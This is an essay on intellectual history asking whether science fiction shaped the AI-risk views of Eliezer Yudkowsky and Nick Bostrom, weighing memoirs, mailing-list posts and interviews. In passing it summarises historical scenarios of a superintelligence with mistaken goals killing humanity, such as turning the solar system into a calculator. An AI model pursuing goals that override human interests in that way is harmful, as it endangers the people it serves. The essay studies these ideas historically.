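Charles Darwin described his debt to the economist Thomas Malthus in old age, but he had also kept notebooks when he first read Malthus. He wrote most of *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958) between May and August 1876. In a passage quoted in Friends of Darwin's *28-Sep-1838*, he recalled that in October 1838, fifteen months after beginning his systematic enquiry, he "happened to read for amusement" Malthus on population. He wrote that long observation had prepared him to appreciate the struggle for existence, and that he saw at once that favourable variations would tend to survive, which at last gave him a theory to work with.

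Historians long disagreed about when Darwin first read Malthus and how much it mattered, because the relevant notebook pages were missing. *Charles Darwin's Notebooks, 1836-1844* (1987) reports that Darwin cut pages out in December 1856 to file them by topic. The missing pages were published in 1967. According to Herbert's *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection*, they include a passage dated 28 September 1838 that establishes when he was reading Malthus, and they record his immediate response to Malthus's importance for his ideas on the origin of species.

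Darwin, 38 years later, correctly remembered the book and its importance, and was only slightly wrong about the date. But he simplified the story around it. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he already had a theory based on reproduction, which he abandoned after reading Malthus, yet he recalled having no theory until Malthus supplied one. Some historians also doubt that the insight was as sudden as he remembered.

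This is encouraging for anyone who has to rely on memoirs, though Darwin had advantages few people have. He kept dated notes, and he had gone back to those pages in 1856, about halfway between the event and the memoir. A reader in 1900 also could not have known which parts of his account to doubt, because Darwin described reading Malthus and the sudden flash of insight in the same passage and with equal confidence.

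### Cooper's phone and Clarke's satellite

One of the most popular examples of fiction inspiring technology looks weaker when checked. Martin Cooper, the Motorola engineer who made the first public call on a handheld mobile phone in 1973, is supposed to have got the idea from Captain Kirk's communicator in *Star Trek*. He supported the story in a 2005 television documentary about the programme's influence on technology. In later interviews, he said his real inspiration was the two-way wrist radio that the comic-strip detective Dick Tracy first wore in 1946. Motorola had also been making handheld two-way radios since the Second World War, so an engineer there would hardly have needed *Star Trek* to think of a handheld phone.

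In his correction, Cooper attributes much less to *Star Trek* but still credits fiction, since Dick Tracy is fiction too. Both accounts are late recollections, and there is no obvious reason to trust the second more than the first. They do show that a sincere and well-placed witness can change his answer.

The novelist Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to the magazine *Wireless World* in February 1945, and set out the details in an article there that October. He explained that three relay stations, orbiting at the height where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, could cover the whole globe. People often say, wrongly, that he predicted the satellite in a science-fiction story. They have also mistaken Vinge's essay on the Singularity for fiction.

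However, George O. Smith had been publishing stories about a radio relay station in space since 1942, and Clarke wrote in his introduction to a later collection of them that they might have influenced him subconsciously. Such unrecognized remembering, called cryptomnesia, is possible, but Clarke could not have known whether it had happened, and he may have been generous to Smith because he was introducing his book.

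### Reasons to claim a novel, and to deny one

Clarke had little to lose by his remark. The founders often have more at stake, and their incentives pull in both directions.

A childhood novel makes a good anecdote because the story is short, the audience may know the book, and the career looks like the fulfilment of an early promise. Journalists like to print such stories. A scholar whose colleagues already think his subject disreputable has a reason to deny fiction's influence. If critics call the whole field science fiction, he gains by saying that he never cared for the genre, and nobody can easily prove him wrong. Bostrom's professed distaste for it should be read with this in mind, though a motive to deny fiction's influence is not evidence of that influence. The audience also matters, as it did with Szilard's letter to Hirst. The same person may play up a novel at a science-fiction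 convention and leave it out of a grant application.

The way an interviewer asks the question also affects the answer. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", before answering questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When the researchers asked why they had given those answers, the students almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third agreed that they had probably had an effect. But these reports did not match the pairs' effects. For one target word nobody reported an influence, and for another, more than twice as many people reported one as the pairs had probably affected.

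An interviewer who never mentions fiction may miss its influence, but asking about it may prompt people to report an influence it didn't have. The Updike experiment gives a rough idea of how weak the evidence from a "yes" can be, since 86% of readers reported an effect that the researchers could not detect. Even if every reader would have reported the effect had it been real, the likelihood ratio would be only 100 ÷ 86, or about 1.16, which would raise a probability of 20% to about 23%. Interviews with AI researchers are less artificial than this experiment, but the problem applies to any study that sets out to ask about fiction, including Dillon's interviews, discussed later.

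### Rules for weighing a self-report

A claim about what a person did is separate from a claim about why it mattered. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know many facts about their own histories. "I read it at fourteen" is such a fact, and a diary or library record can sometimes confirm it. "It made me afraid of AI" is an explanation and deserves less trust, even from the same person in the same sentence. Among denials, "I never read it" is likewise more reliable than "I read it, but it had no effect".

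A person's account of what influenced them adds almost nothing if a stranger could have written it knowing only that the person liked science fiction and worried about AI. It deserves more weight when it includes something the stranger would not have predicted, such as an obscure story or a particular step in an argument that the speaker says came from fiction.

An early, unprompted remark is better evidence than a late answer to a direct question. The first time a person told the story is worth finding because no audience had yet rewarded it. A statement against the speaker's interests also deserves more weight than one that helps him. For example, a scholar who tells a sceptical committee that a novel got him interested in the subject is more believable than one who says so at a science fiction convention.

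## What did Yudkowsky read before he came to fear AI?

Yudkowsky's early thinking is unusually well documented. He was posting to the Extropians' email list at seventeen, and in September 2008 he published the "Coming of Age" series, autobiographical essays about how badly he had once misjudged AI. His story has three separate steps: his childhood reading, which included science fiction; his decision in 1996 to spend his life bringing about the Singularity; and his alarm about AI, which came between about 2000 and 2003.

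| Date | What happened | What he was reading or using | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1988–89 | Reads Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at nine | Nonfiction by a novelist | 2008 essay |
| By 1995 | Has read plenty of science fiction | Mostly fiction | 1998 post and 2008 essay |
| 1996 | Reads Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* and decides to work for the Singularity | An author's commentary in a book of stories | 1998 post |
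| November 1996 | Publishes "Staring into the Singularity" | Vinge's idea and some arithmetic | Announcement from that day |
| 1997 or 1998 | Notices that nanotechnology could end the human race | A debate among technologists | 2008 essay |
| September 1998 | Accepts that a superintelligence might kill everyone, and still wants one | His own reasoning | Post from that day |
| 1999–2000 | Writes a plan for reaching the Singularity and co-founds his institute | His own reasoning | Plan from that time |
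| About 2000–2003 | Comes to see AI as a danger | Arguments about goals | Mostly later accounts |

### Hope at the age of nine

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) called Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* one of his major childhood influences. Pournelle wrote science-fiction novels, but this is a book of science columns, most of which he had written for the magazine *Galaxy*. Yudkowsky read it as a reply to Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome, who warned that the Earth was running out of resources, and to people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. From it he learned to divide the world into the scientists and engineers who had raised everyone's standard of living and the sort of people who had once opposed smallpox vaccination and steam engines. He became "allergized" to anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, and assumed that such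 people wanted either easy applause or a ban.

So the book he singled out from his childhood made him less ready to worry about AI. It is nonfiction, although a nine-year-old boy was much more likely to come across it if he liked science fiction.

Yudkowsky also read novels. In September 1998, a few days before he turned nineteen, he posted *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) to the Extropians. In it he recalled that when he was younger he had wanted to explore the galaxy, live more or less for ever, and walk as an uploaded mind through his favourite worlds of science fiction and fantasy. He said that he had grown up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's nonfiction book about scientists with extravagant plans, such as transferring human minds to computers. He seems to have got the idea of uploading from Regis's book and the worlds he wanted to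 visit from novels.

Fiction may also have shaped how he thought about danger. Pournelle often warned that one carelessly sealed pressure suit will kill you in space. According to *Raised in Technophilia*, the warning made little impression on Yudkowsky because in the novels this happened to other characters, and the hero seldom died halfway through. The novels made him feel safe. This is the most specific thing he has written about how novels affected his beliefs, and it carries some weight because a stranger would be unlikely to guess it.

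In the same essay, he asked readers not to blame Pournelle, his father or science fiction for his mistakes, since his own personality had determined which lessons he absorbed. His father used to say that if the present system had existed a century earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. Yudkowsky could have got both the books and the optimism from his home, in which case the books were less important than they seem.

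Science fiction probably contributed to Yudkowsky's optimism, along with his father and Pournelle's columns. The main evidence is a memoir written about twenty years later, but the 1998 post supports it, and he had no obvious reason to invent a cheerful childhood. Neither account connects his childhood reading with fear of machines.

### Page 47

In 1996 Yudkowsky borrowed *True Names and Other Dangers*, Vinge's 1987 collection, from a library. In the 1998 post, he says that the second paragraph of page 47 changed his life. Vinge wrote there that the creation of minds greater than our own would bring history to "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. Yudkowsky thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

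Page 47 almost certainly belongs to one of Vinge's notes on his stories. If it belonged to a story, then a piece of fiction converted the best-known founder of the field. Locus, the trade magazine of science fiction, indexed the book as five stories "plus author's notes", and Author Wars' *True Names ... and Other Dangers*, a bibliographic entry, lists a short introduction by Vinge to each story. Neither gives page numbers for the notes, so the identification depends on the passage itself, in which Vinge writes as an author about his work. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, reposted a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in which he had quoted more of the passage. It begins with Vinge recalling that he had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and fallen over an abyss. A web page on the book by Leggiere (1998), *True Names...And Other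 Dangers*, puts the same words beside a sentence about how the best "we writers" can do is creep up on the Singularity.

The "foreword" that Yudkowsky quoted at the top of the 1998 post is also commentary. In it Vinge remembers wanting interstellar empires, supercomputers and effective immortality. He used nearly the same words in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), in the introduction to "Bookworm, Run!", the first story he wrote that sold. According to an extract on the book's Barnes & Noble page, Vinge was a high-school senior in 1962 when he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. His plot included experiments on chimpanzees before the human trial. His younger sister thought everything except the chimpanzee sounded dull, so he wrote about the chimpanzee and put off the "important" story with a human hero. He probably found the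 abyss when he thought about that hero, because an author can't write the thoughts of someone far more intelligent than himself.

Under the rule that texts are classified by their content, the text that converted Yudkowsky was nonfiction. But it was about Vinge's difficulty writing a story, and only someone browsing for science fiction was likely to find it. That difficulty therefore indirectly influenced Yudkowsky.

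Yudkowsky would probably have met the idea within a year or two even if he had not read page 47 of the library book. Vinge had made the same argument at greater length in his 1993 essay. By November 1996 Yudkowsky was writing to an email list whose members discussed such ideas, and he says on his website that he had been online since a rather young age. A boy of sixteen or seventeen might have responded differently to the same idea a year later, but there is no way to check.

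There is good evidence that the passage converted Yudkowsky. His 1998 post is also a recollection, but of something only about two years earlier, and he cited the page and paragraph without being asked. Its weakness is that Vinge took part in the list's debate that month, so Yudkowsky had a reason to be generous to him.

Ten years later he told the story without Vinge. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, one of the 2008 essays, he said only that he "encountered the concept of intelligence explosion" in 1996. He denied that it was a thunderbolt of revelation and said it was obvious in retrospect, though he knew at once what he would do with his life. He may have left Vinge out because the essay is about intelligence, not books. But someone who read only the 2008 version would not learn that a volume of science fiction was involved, so we should be careful with founders whose later accounts don't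 mention fiction and whose early posts do not survive.

### Why he expected a kind superintelligence

On 18 November 1996, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced the essay that came out of this conversion, "Staring into the Singularity". The essay was meant to impress on readers how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be, the theme of page 47. It offered them an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

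The essay's best-known argument is a calculation, which he repeated in his letter to *Dr. Dobb's*. Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In the letter he described the idea that the curve goes to infinity as something he had speculated "half-seriously". Physical limits would stop it long before that.

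Yudkowsky had a separate argument that the resulting minds would be friendly, and *My Childhood Death Spiral* traces it to quarrels at home. When he questioned Judaism, his parents told him that experience and maturity counted for more than intelligence. He decided that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. When somebody later asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he dismissed the question because it sounded like his parents' argument.

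He reasoned roughly as follows. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics. Nobody can explain to a chimpanzee the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard puzzle about when to cooperate with someone who might betray you. Intelligence therefore has a great deal to do with morality, and a mind far more intelligent than a human's should also be far more moral. The first two steps are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a mind can understand a moral argument without caring about it.

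No novel appears in this argument, and the essay uses fiction only as a warning about people. Yudkowsky wrote that by 1995 he had read enough science fiction to recognise the traps that clever teenagers fall into. He disliked the genre's Nietzschean strain, and he would not propose a new world order with himself on top because a stock villain would do that. He insisted that everyone, including himself, needed more intelligence. He had learned to be suspicious of clever people who want power, but he did not extend that suspicion to intelligent machines.

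### How he became afraid

Nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom, first shook his confidence. According to *Raised in Technophilia*, in 1997 or 1998 he argued with fellow enthusiasts who thought defending against nanotechnological weapons would be easy. When some proposed walls of diamond, he pointed out that diamond will not stop a nuclear bomb and that attack had had the advantage over defence since 1945. By the end of the argument, he had noticed for the first time that everyone might die.

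He concluded from this that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, and he continued with his existing plan rather than becoming cautious about AI. He later thought that he should have stopped then and re-examined everything.

The 1998 post gives a more disturbing picture of him at this time than the memoir does. He was still sure that "the Powers", his word for superintelligent beings, would be ethical, but he no longer thought that this would stop them "taking us apart for spare atoms". He had earlier assumed that they would erase humanity only if it threatened them, but now he allowed that efficiency alone might require it. He accepted this prospect, arguing that all previous generations had died and that it would not be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his commitment to the Singularity would hardly change whether the probabilities of the dark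 outcomes were 0% or 90%.

By September 1998 Yudkowsky already believed that superhuman machines might kill everyone, but he did not yet think people should try to prevent it. Critics who look for the novel or film that gave him the image of deadly machines are therefore looking for the source of a belief that he held for at least two years without alarm. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) was still working out the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity, and he proposed an institution for the purpose. He co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000.

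The missing half of his concern about AI came when he stopped believing that superintelligence brings morality with it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another of the 2008 essays, he wrote that his old view collapsed when he fully understood the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that steers the world towards some outcomes over others, such as evolution or a human planner. If intelligence is the power to steer, then having a lot of it doesn't determine which outcomes a machine steers towards, and a brilliant machine could pursue a worthless goal.

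Yudkowsky argued on his website that a superintelligence able to rewrite itself would tend to keep even a worthless goal rather than replace it with a better one. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and does not want them now. In the same way, a mind advanced enough to alter itself precisely will judge each change by the goals it already has. The future may therefore depend on the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself, since it would have no reason to correct them if its builders got them wrong.

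Together, the two arguments removed the consolation of 1998, because humanity might die giving birth to something that was not greater in any sense Yudkowsky cared about. Years later he told the science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that all his institute's worry would turn out to have been unnecessary if moral insight came automatically to every sufficiently advanced AI. He had believed at seventeen that it did, and he became afraid when he gave up that belief.

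This account has weaknesses. Yudkowsky wrote the 2008 essays to teach readers about rationality, so he had a motive to describe his change of mind as a series of arguments. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he also admitted that he was unsure of the order of events, let alone the years, that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he could not stand reading his old writing. Unlike Darwin, he seems to have relied mostly on memory.

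Still, the documents from the time fit his account fairly well. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, his book-length design from 2001, is about how an AI's goals could go wrong. Its table of contents includes "Non-malicious Mistake" and "Subgoal Stomp", in which a step towards a goal ends up overriding the goal. These are worries about engineering faults rather than a robot rebellion. In a comment under the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky added that he had never thought automated robotic weapons were a probable cause of total extinction, which counts against the idea that he got the fear from *The Terminator*.

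Yudkowsky's response to *A Fire Upon the Deep* also counts against fiction as the cause of his alarm. By 1998 he knew the novel, which features a malign superintelligence and is about as direct a warning as science fiction had to offer. It was by the author he admired most, and he read it while trying to bring superintelligence about, yet for years it did not frighten him. It may have had a delayed effect, but he has given no evidence of one.

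Much of Yudkowsky's early optimism came from science fiction, but Pournelle's nonfiction and Yudkowsky's father also contributed a lot to it, and Vinge's commentary gave it a goal. His later fear of AI came from argument rather than fiction.

### Did fiction supply the frame?

A critic can accept this history and still object that Yudkowsky always worked from a premise that came from novelists. He went from hoping for godlike machines to fearing them, but in both periods he assumed they were coming, and the critic would consider the change from hope to fear minor compared with that assumption.

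His early writing gives the critic ample evidence of fiction's influence. It borrows "Powers", Vinge's word for superhuman minds in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, Yudkowsky (1998) listed reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone, and labelled the resulting futures with the titles of novels. If the superintelligences left our universe, the result would be *Marooned in Realtime*. If they set aside a tiny fraction of their computing power for their creators, it would be Greg Egan's *Permutation City*. Another future combined *Permutation City* with *A Fire Upon the Deep* and the Culture, the rich society of humans and machines in Iain M. Banks's novels. Five of the first eight items take their label or idea from a novelist. In the 2008 essay on technophilia, he still swore by Ghu, a joke god of science-fiction fans.

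Yudkowsky also seems to have got part of the theory from fiction. In his letter to *Dr. Dobb's*, he referred readers to the opening pages of Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* to explain that enhanced minds are better at enhancing minds. Good, a statistician, had published that idea decades before the novel, and on his website, Yudkowsky later credited it to Good. He may just have been improving his references for a new audience, but we would also expect the change if he had met the idea in Vinge and later learned that Vinge got it from Good.

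The novels' contributions to the 1998 list are less helpful to the critic, because they are ways for people to survive. Vinge needed human characters, so in *A Fire Upon the Deep* he made superhuman thought possible only at the fringes of the galaxy. Yudkowsky admired the audacity of this, but rated it "not plausible" and could not see how it would happen outside science fiction. He was using stories as a source of hypotheses and rejecting some of them.

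The central argument in the same document does without them. Max More, a philosopher and a leading Extropian, had doubted that human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. Yudkowsky answered that an AI which understood its own program could make it more efficient, that greater efficiency would give it more intelligence, and that more intelligence would let it find further efficiencies. Everything depends on whether the gains shrink or grow. He gave the same argument to Horgan in a neater form. Suppose an improvement of size δ lets the AI find another of size kδ, and so on. The total gain is

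δ(1 + k + k² + k³ + …).

If k is ½, the sum is 2δ and the process dies out. As long as k stays above 1, the sum grows without limit, and the result is an intelligence explosion. A reader can follow or dispute this argument without having read a novel. In 1998 Yudkowsky conceded more than once that More could be right, and considered the possibility that progress would stall at about the human level. Someone who merely assumed that the future would be like a novel would have had little reason to take that possibility seriously.

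An argument that works without fiction can still have a history that involves fiction. Yudkowsky might never have asked what k was if page 47 had not persuaded him that the question was worth spending his life on, so fiction prepared him to take the idea seriously. The critic's wider claim, that stories supplied everything Yudkowsky argued with, is wrong because the stories he cited do not contain the arguments about goals, efficiency and self-modification.

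He has since become a sharp critic of arguing from stories. In an October 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence, he complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people often responded with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He wrote that an author chooses events because they make a good story, so a film is no evidence about what would really happen. Even people who remember that the film is invented still start from its scenario and adjust it, and so neglect the many possibilities that no screenwriter has used. The same objection applied to his 1998 list, because futures that had appeared in novels were easier for him to think of than those that had not, and he had no way to count the ones he had missed.

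Yudkowsky expressed similar views in his interview with Horgan, calling AI in film "universally awful", with *Ex Machina* the nearest thing to an exception. He writes fiction himself, including a Harry Potter novel that brought many readers to his work, and told Horgan that nonfiction conveys knowledge while fiction conveys experience. When Horgan called the Singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky answered that you cannot forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. This is a sound defence of his forecast, but it doesn't explain where the forecast came from.

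Yudkowsky has also disowned his writing from the time of that list. On the front page of his website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Elsewhere on the site, he gives the cutoff as 2002 and calls everything up to then "completely obsolete". It would be unfair to quote the 1998 post as his present view of human extinction, but the post is still just as good evidence of what he had read. He leaves page 47 out of his later accounts.

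## Did Bostrom's concern owe anything to fiction?

Bostrom says that he read no science fiction, whereas Yudkowsky has described the science fiction he grew up with, down to the page number. If Bostrom is right, the claim that the founders learned their fear of AI from novels is wrong about the man whose book brought that fear to the general public. Fiction could then have influenced him only through films or other people.

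### What he has said

In 2015 Khatchadourian reported that Bostrom dislikes science fiction. "I've never been keen on stories that just try to present 'wow' ideas," Bostrom told him, comparing them to films that rely on stunts and explosions. He cared whether anyone could find a good reason to change their credence function (the probabilities a person gives to different claims), which a vivid story about a strange future doesn't necessarily provide.

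That remark is about taste, and someone could read a lot of science fiction and still dislike novels that offer only ideas. Raskin's later *Interview with Nick Bostrom* is more useful because it covers what Bostrom read. Asked whether he had read science fiction when he was younger, Bostrom answered "No." He said he had not really been into it since, although many of his friends and colleagues were "big science fiction aficionados".

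The interview is undated. Bostrom uses the past tense when he talks about running the Future of Humanity Institute, which puts the interview after April 2024. He also mentions a World Cup final still to come, probably the men's final of July 2026. So he was describing his childhood more than 35 years later.

### From Schopenhauer to superintelligence

By his own account, Bostrom had no interest in books until he was about fifteen, because he associated them with school. Then in 1989 he borrowed a library anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy, including work by Nietzsche and Schopenhauer, and followed up its citations. According to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), his first degree covered philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence. He could therefore have learned about AI as a science before he met any futurists.

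In 1995 Bostrom wrote a poem in Swedish called "Requiem", which he summarised for Khatchadourian. In it, a brave general oversleeps, gallops after his troops, hears a jet overhead and realises that courage is no match for machines. The poem has nothing to do with AI, but it shows that Bostrom was already thinking about machines making human virtues obsolete before he discovered the Extropians' email list in 1996.

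Bostrom was a graduate student in London by then. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at prediction, because he thought technology was advancing exponentially. The paper's epigraph comes from *Macbeth*. In his first paper on superintelligence, from 1998, he argued that people would build superior artificial intellects if they could guarantee that these would never harm anyone, and would probably build them even without that guarantee.

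Bostrom's doctoral thesis centred on the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability theory to draw a conclusion about human extinction. If 100 billion people have been born so far and there will only ever be 200 billion, half of all people have already been born. If there will be 100 trillion, only one in a thousand has. Someone who treats himself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live is 500 times as likely to be among the first 100 billion in the first case as in the second, so he should raise his estimate of the chance that humanity ends soon. Bostrom came to think that the argument may be sound in theory but that some of the conditions for applying it to us do not hold. Even so, working on it for years gave him a reason to think about extinction that did not come from fiction.

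Bostrom (2002) brought these interests together in *Existential Risks*. He defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He explained in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that the paper began as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group. *Existential Risks* lists ways humanity could end suddenly, roughly in order of probability. A badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we are living in. In his example, somebody tells the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

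Bostrom came to focus on AI only gradually. Around 2009 he was working on a large book about existential risks, and the chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology came to seem less compelling while the one on AI kept growing. Eventually he pasted it into a new file, which became *Superintelligence* (2014). This is weak evidence that his concern didn't come from fiction, since someone who had been afraid of robots since boyhood would more probably have started with them.

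### How far to believe him

Both denials came late, and Bostrom had a motive for making them. In the same 2015 profile, he complained that cranks, popular media and science fiction had traditionally occupied his subject and set its "baseline" for rigour. He thought academics stayed away because they did not want to be taken for crackpots.

In the opening of *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) credited the new way of thinking about humanity's future to leading computer scientists, neuroscientists and nanotechnologists. He did not mention novelists there, although the people he was talking to at the time read many novels.

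Even so, his answer to Raskin deserves a good deal of weight. It is about what he read rather than what influenced him. He had already told Raskin that he ignored literature, science and philosophy as a child, so he was not singling out science fiction. He also had less to gain from such a denial by then, since AI risk was no longer an obscure subject. The interview does show that he looks after his image. He refused to name the music he exercises to, because it is "not consistently highbrow". But he refused openly instead of giving a false answer.

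In his denial, Bostrom didn't specify when "younger" ended, and his self-education after 1989 included literature. The denial also doesn't cover films. For his institute's logo, he chose the black monolith from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, stood on one corner to suggest instability, and the institute displayed a poster of HAL 9000. These choices suggest that he may know science-fiction films well even though he avoids the novels. They can't show where his concern came from, because he founded the institute in 2005, years after he first wrote about the danger.

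Bostrom's concern probably did not come from a novel he had read, though a library record or a letter from the early 1990s could still show that his account is wrong.

### What the Extropians were reading

Fiction could have reached Bostrom through the list he joined in 1996. *The Extropian Creed*, a history of the movement, describes the magazine that preceded the list as "a wild mix of sci-fi-meets-reality thinking". In February 1998 a member asked for novels about posthumans, and Anders Sandberg, who later took a doctorate in computational neuroscience, suggested Egan's *Permutation City*, Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* and several others. That August Sandberg also recommended Greg Bear's *Blood Music* as "probably one of the few real Singularity stories around". Members also collected novels in which Extropians appeared, and Lorrey (1998) contributed one that first presents them as a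 sort of mafia. Some novelists evidently knew about the movement, so it may also have influenced fiction.

However, the members did not treat novels as authorities. In October 1997, when Max More was choosing books for the reading list attached to the movement's principles, he, Sandberg and Yudkowsky discussed popular works on AI, consciousness and complex systems.

Sandberg later became one of Bostrom's closest colleagues. He began working at the institute in January 2006, and Ough recounts that they lodged together in the philosopher Derek Parfit's house. Sandberg is presumably one of the aficionados Bostrom had in mind. But by 2006 Bostrom had been writing about dangerous superintelligence for eight years, so only their contact in the late 1990s could help explain his concern.

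The archives show that Bostrom exchanged arguments with these people. In September 1998 he debated the timing of the Singularity with Vinge. Finney (1998) quotes the economist Robin Hanson complaining that Vinge had answered More's objection only by referring him to a reply to Bostrom. In a draft paper, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) thanked eleven people for discussion and comments. At least four of them, Finney, Hanson, Mitchell Porter and Yudkowsky, had posted in the debate with Vinge that Finney and colleagues preserve.

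Bostrom and Yudkowsky also described very similar faults. Bostrom blamed the killing in his calculator example on a programmer who mistakenly promotes a subgoal to a supergoal, and Yudkowsky called a very similar fault "Subgoal Stomp" in his 2001 design. The two men corresponded often, so one of them may well have taken the idea from the other. Yudkowsky had come to the subject through Vinge's notes on his own stories, so Vinge's trouble with a plot could have indirectly influenced Bostrom's paper, even though Bostrom says he never read such stories.

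But each link passed on an argument, and nobody has shown that any of them also passed on fiction to Bostrom. Nobody has found a post in which he discusses a novel, and none of the eighteen works in the 2001 draft's reference list is fiction. He could also have met the concern on the mailing list as plain argument. In *A double feature on the extropians*, a writer who went through the archive reports being constantly surprised that members had already covered so much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk in 1996.

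The records show that Bostrom was in contact with keen readers of science fiction and took their arguments seriously. His papers don't show whether those readers would have arrived at the same arguments without the novels.

### The simulation argument and *The Matrix*

Bostrom's simulation argument, his best-known idea outside AI, seems to come straight from *The Matrix* (1999), in which intelligent machines keep people in tanks and feed them a simulated world. Bostrom circulated a draft in May 2001 and published the paper in 2003. The argument is separate from AI risk, but it is a good test of how much an obvious resemblance to fiction proves.

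The draft starts from estimates of computing power. A computer with the mass of a large planet could run the entire mental history of humankind in less than a ten-millionth of a second, so an advanced "posthuman" civilisation could afford to simulate its ancestors a vast number of times. Let *d* be the probability that humanity dies out before reaching that stage, *f* the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run such simulations, and *N* the average number that each of those runs. The probability that you are in a simulation is then

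(1 − *d*)*fN* ÷ [(1 − *d*)*fN* + 1].

For illustration, if *d* is one half, *f* is 1% and *N* is a million, then (1 − *d*)*fN* is 5,000, and the probability is 5,000 ÷ 5,001, or 99.98%. For the probability to fall to 1% with the same *N*, (1 − *d*)*f* would have to be about one in a hundred million. Bostrom therefore concluded that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation like ours gets that far, almost none of those that do want to run the simulations, or we are almost certainly in one.

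Raskin asked whether the paper had come out before *The Matrix*. Bostrom said it had not, but that the film had not inspired it. He said he did not know whether he had seen the film when it was released, though he had certainly seen it at some point.

*The Matrix* came out two years before the draft, so the claim that it inspired the argument passes the hoop test and remains possible. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, says that he tried a rudimentary version on colleagues over coffee for "a couple of years" before he worked out the final form one evening at the gym. He gave almost the same account in 2008, often in the same words, so the two count as one recollection. Counting back from May 2001 puts the rudimentary version in about 1999, the year of the film. A note of the argument dated 1998 would rule out the film as the inspiration, but none is known.

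*The Matrix* shares a scenario with Bostrom's paper but lacks the reasoning that made the paper famous. The people in the film have real bodies in tanks. Each simulated life needs one living person, so simulated people can never outnumber real ones. Bostrom's argument requires enormous numbers of minds that exist only as programs. The film is closer to the old sceptical puzzle of how you could know that you are not a brain in a vat. Bostrom insists in the FAQ that the simulation argument is different from that puzzle, because it starts by trusting what science tells us about computers and draws a conclusion from that.

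That reasoning did appear earlier in nonfiction. In a 1995 interview, excerpted in Boing Boing's *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation* (2007), the roboticist Hans Moravec said that robots would re-create us any number of times, whereas the original world exists at most once. He concluded that, statistically, we are much more likely to be in a simulation. This is the central step of Bostrom's argument, and Moravec made it four years before *The Matrix*. Bostrom knew Moravec's work and cited two of his books in the draft, though for other points.

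A commenter under *How did Nick Bostrom come up with the "Simulation argument"?* suggests that Bostrom met the idea in Moravec's work and forgot the source (cryptomnesia). Another participant replies that Bostrom may never have seen the interview, and that a search of Moravec's *Mind Children* found no explicit statement of the idea. Bostrom may equally have thought of it himself. In *Does it come with a 14-Gyr warranty?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that the argument occurred to him as a teenager and guesses that it occurred to many others. He doesn't say exactly when, so he might have seen the film first.

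If fiction did contribute, *Permutation City* is a better candidate than *The Matrix*, because Egan's novel is about minds that run as software. Members of the list were debating its premise in 2000, and Sandberg argued that on one theory of existence you could do what its characters do. The early record contains more about the list's assumptions than about any story. In a post written no later than May 2001, Bostrom used the argument against what he called the "naive transhumanist dogma" that our descendants will run simulations of their ancestors. He seems to have started from his friends' expectations and found that they had an awkward consequence.

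The references to science fiction came afterwards. By July 2001 Yudkowsky was joking on the list that nobody had found any flaws in the Matrix yet. The draft had opened with the philosophy of mind, but the published version, *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), opens with the words "Many works of science fiction". *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2003), a newspaper article from the same year, begins with *The Matrix* and immediately calls its scenario "ridiculous". *Why Make a Matrix?*, a popular version on his website, calls the simulations "Matrices". Bostrom added the film as an illustration to an argument he already had, though a reader who knew only these later texts could easily think the argument began with the film. This sequence is unusually well documented, but it doesn't rule out that the film had also influenced him earlier.

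### Good-story bias

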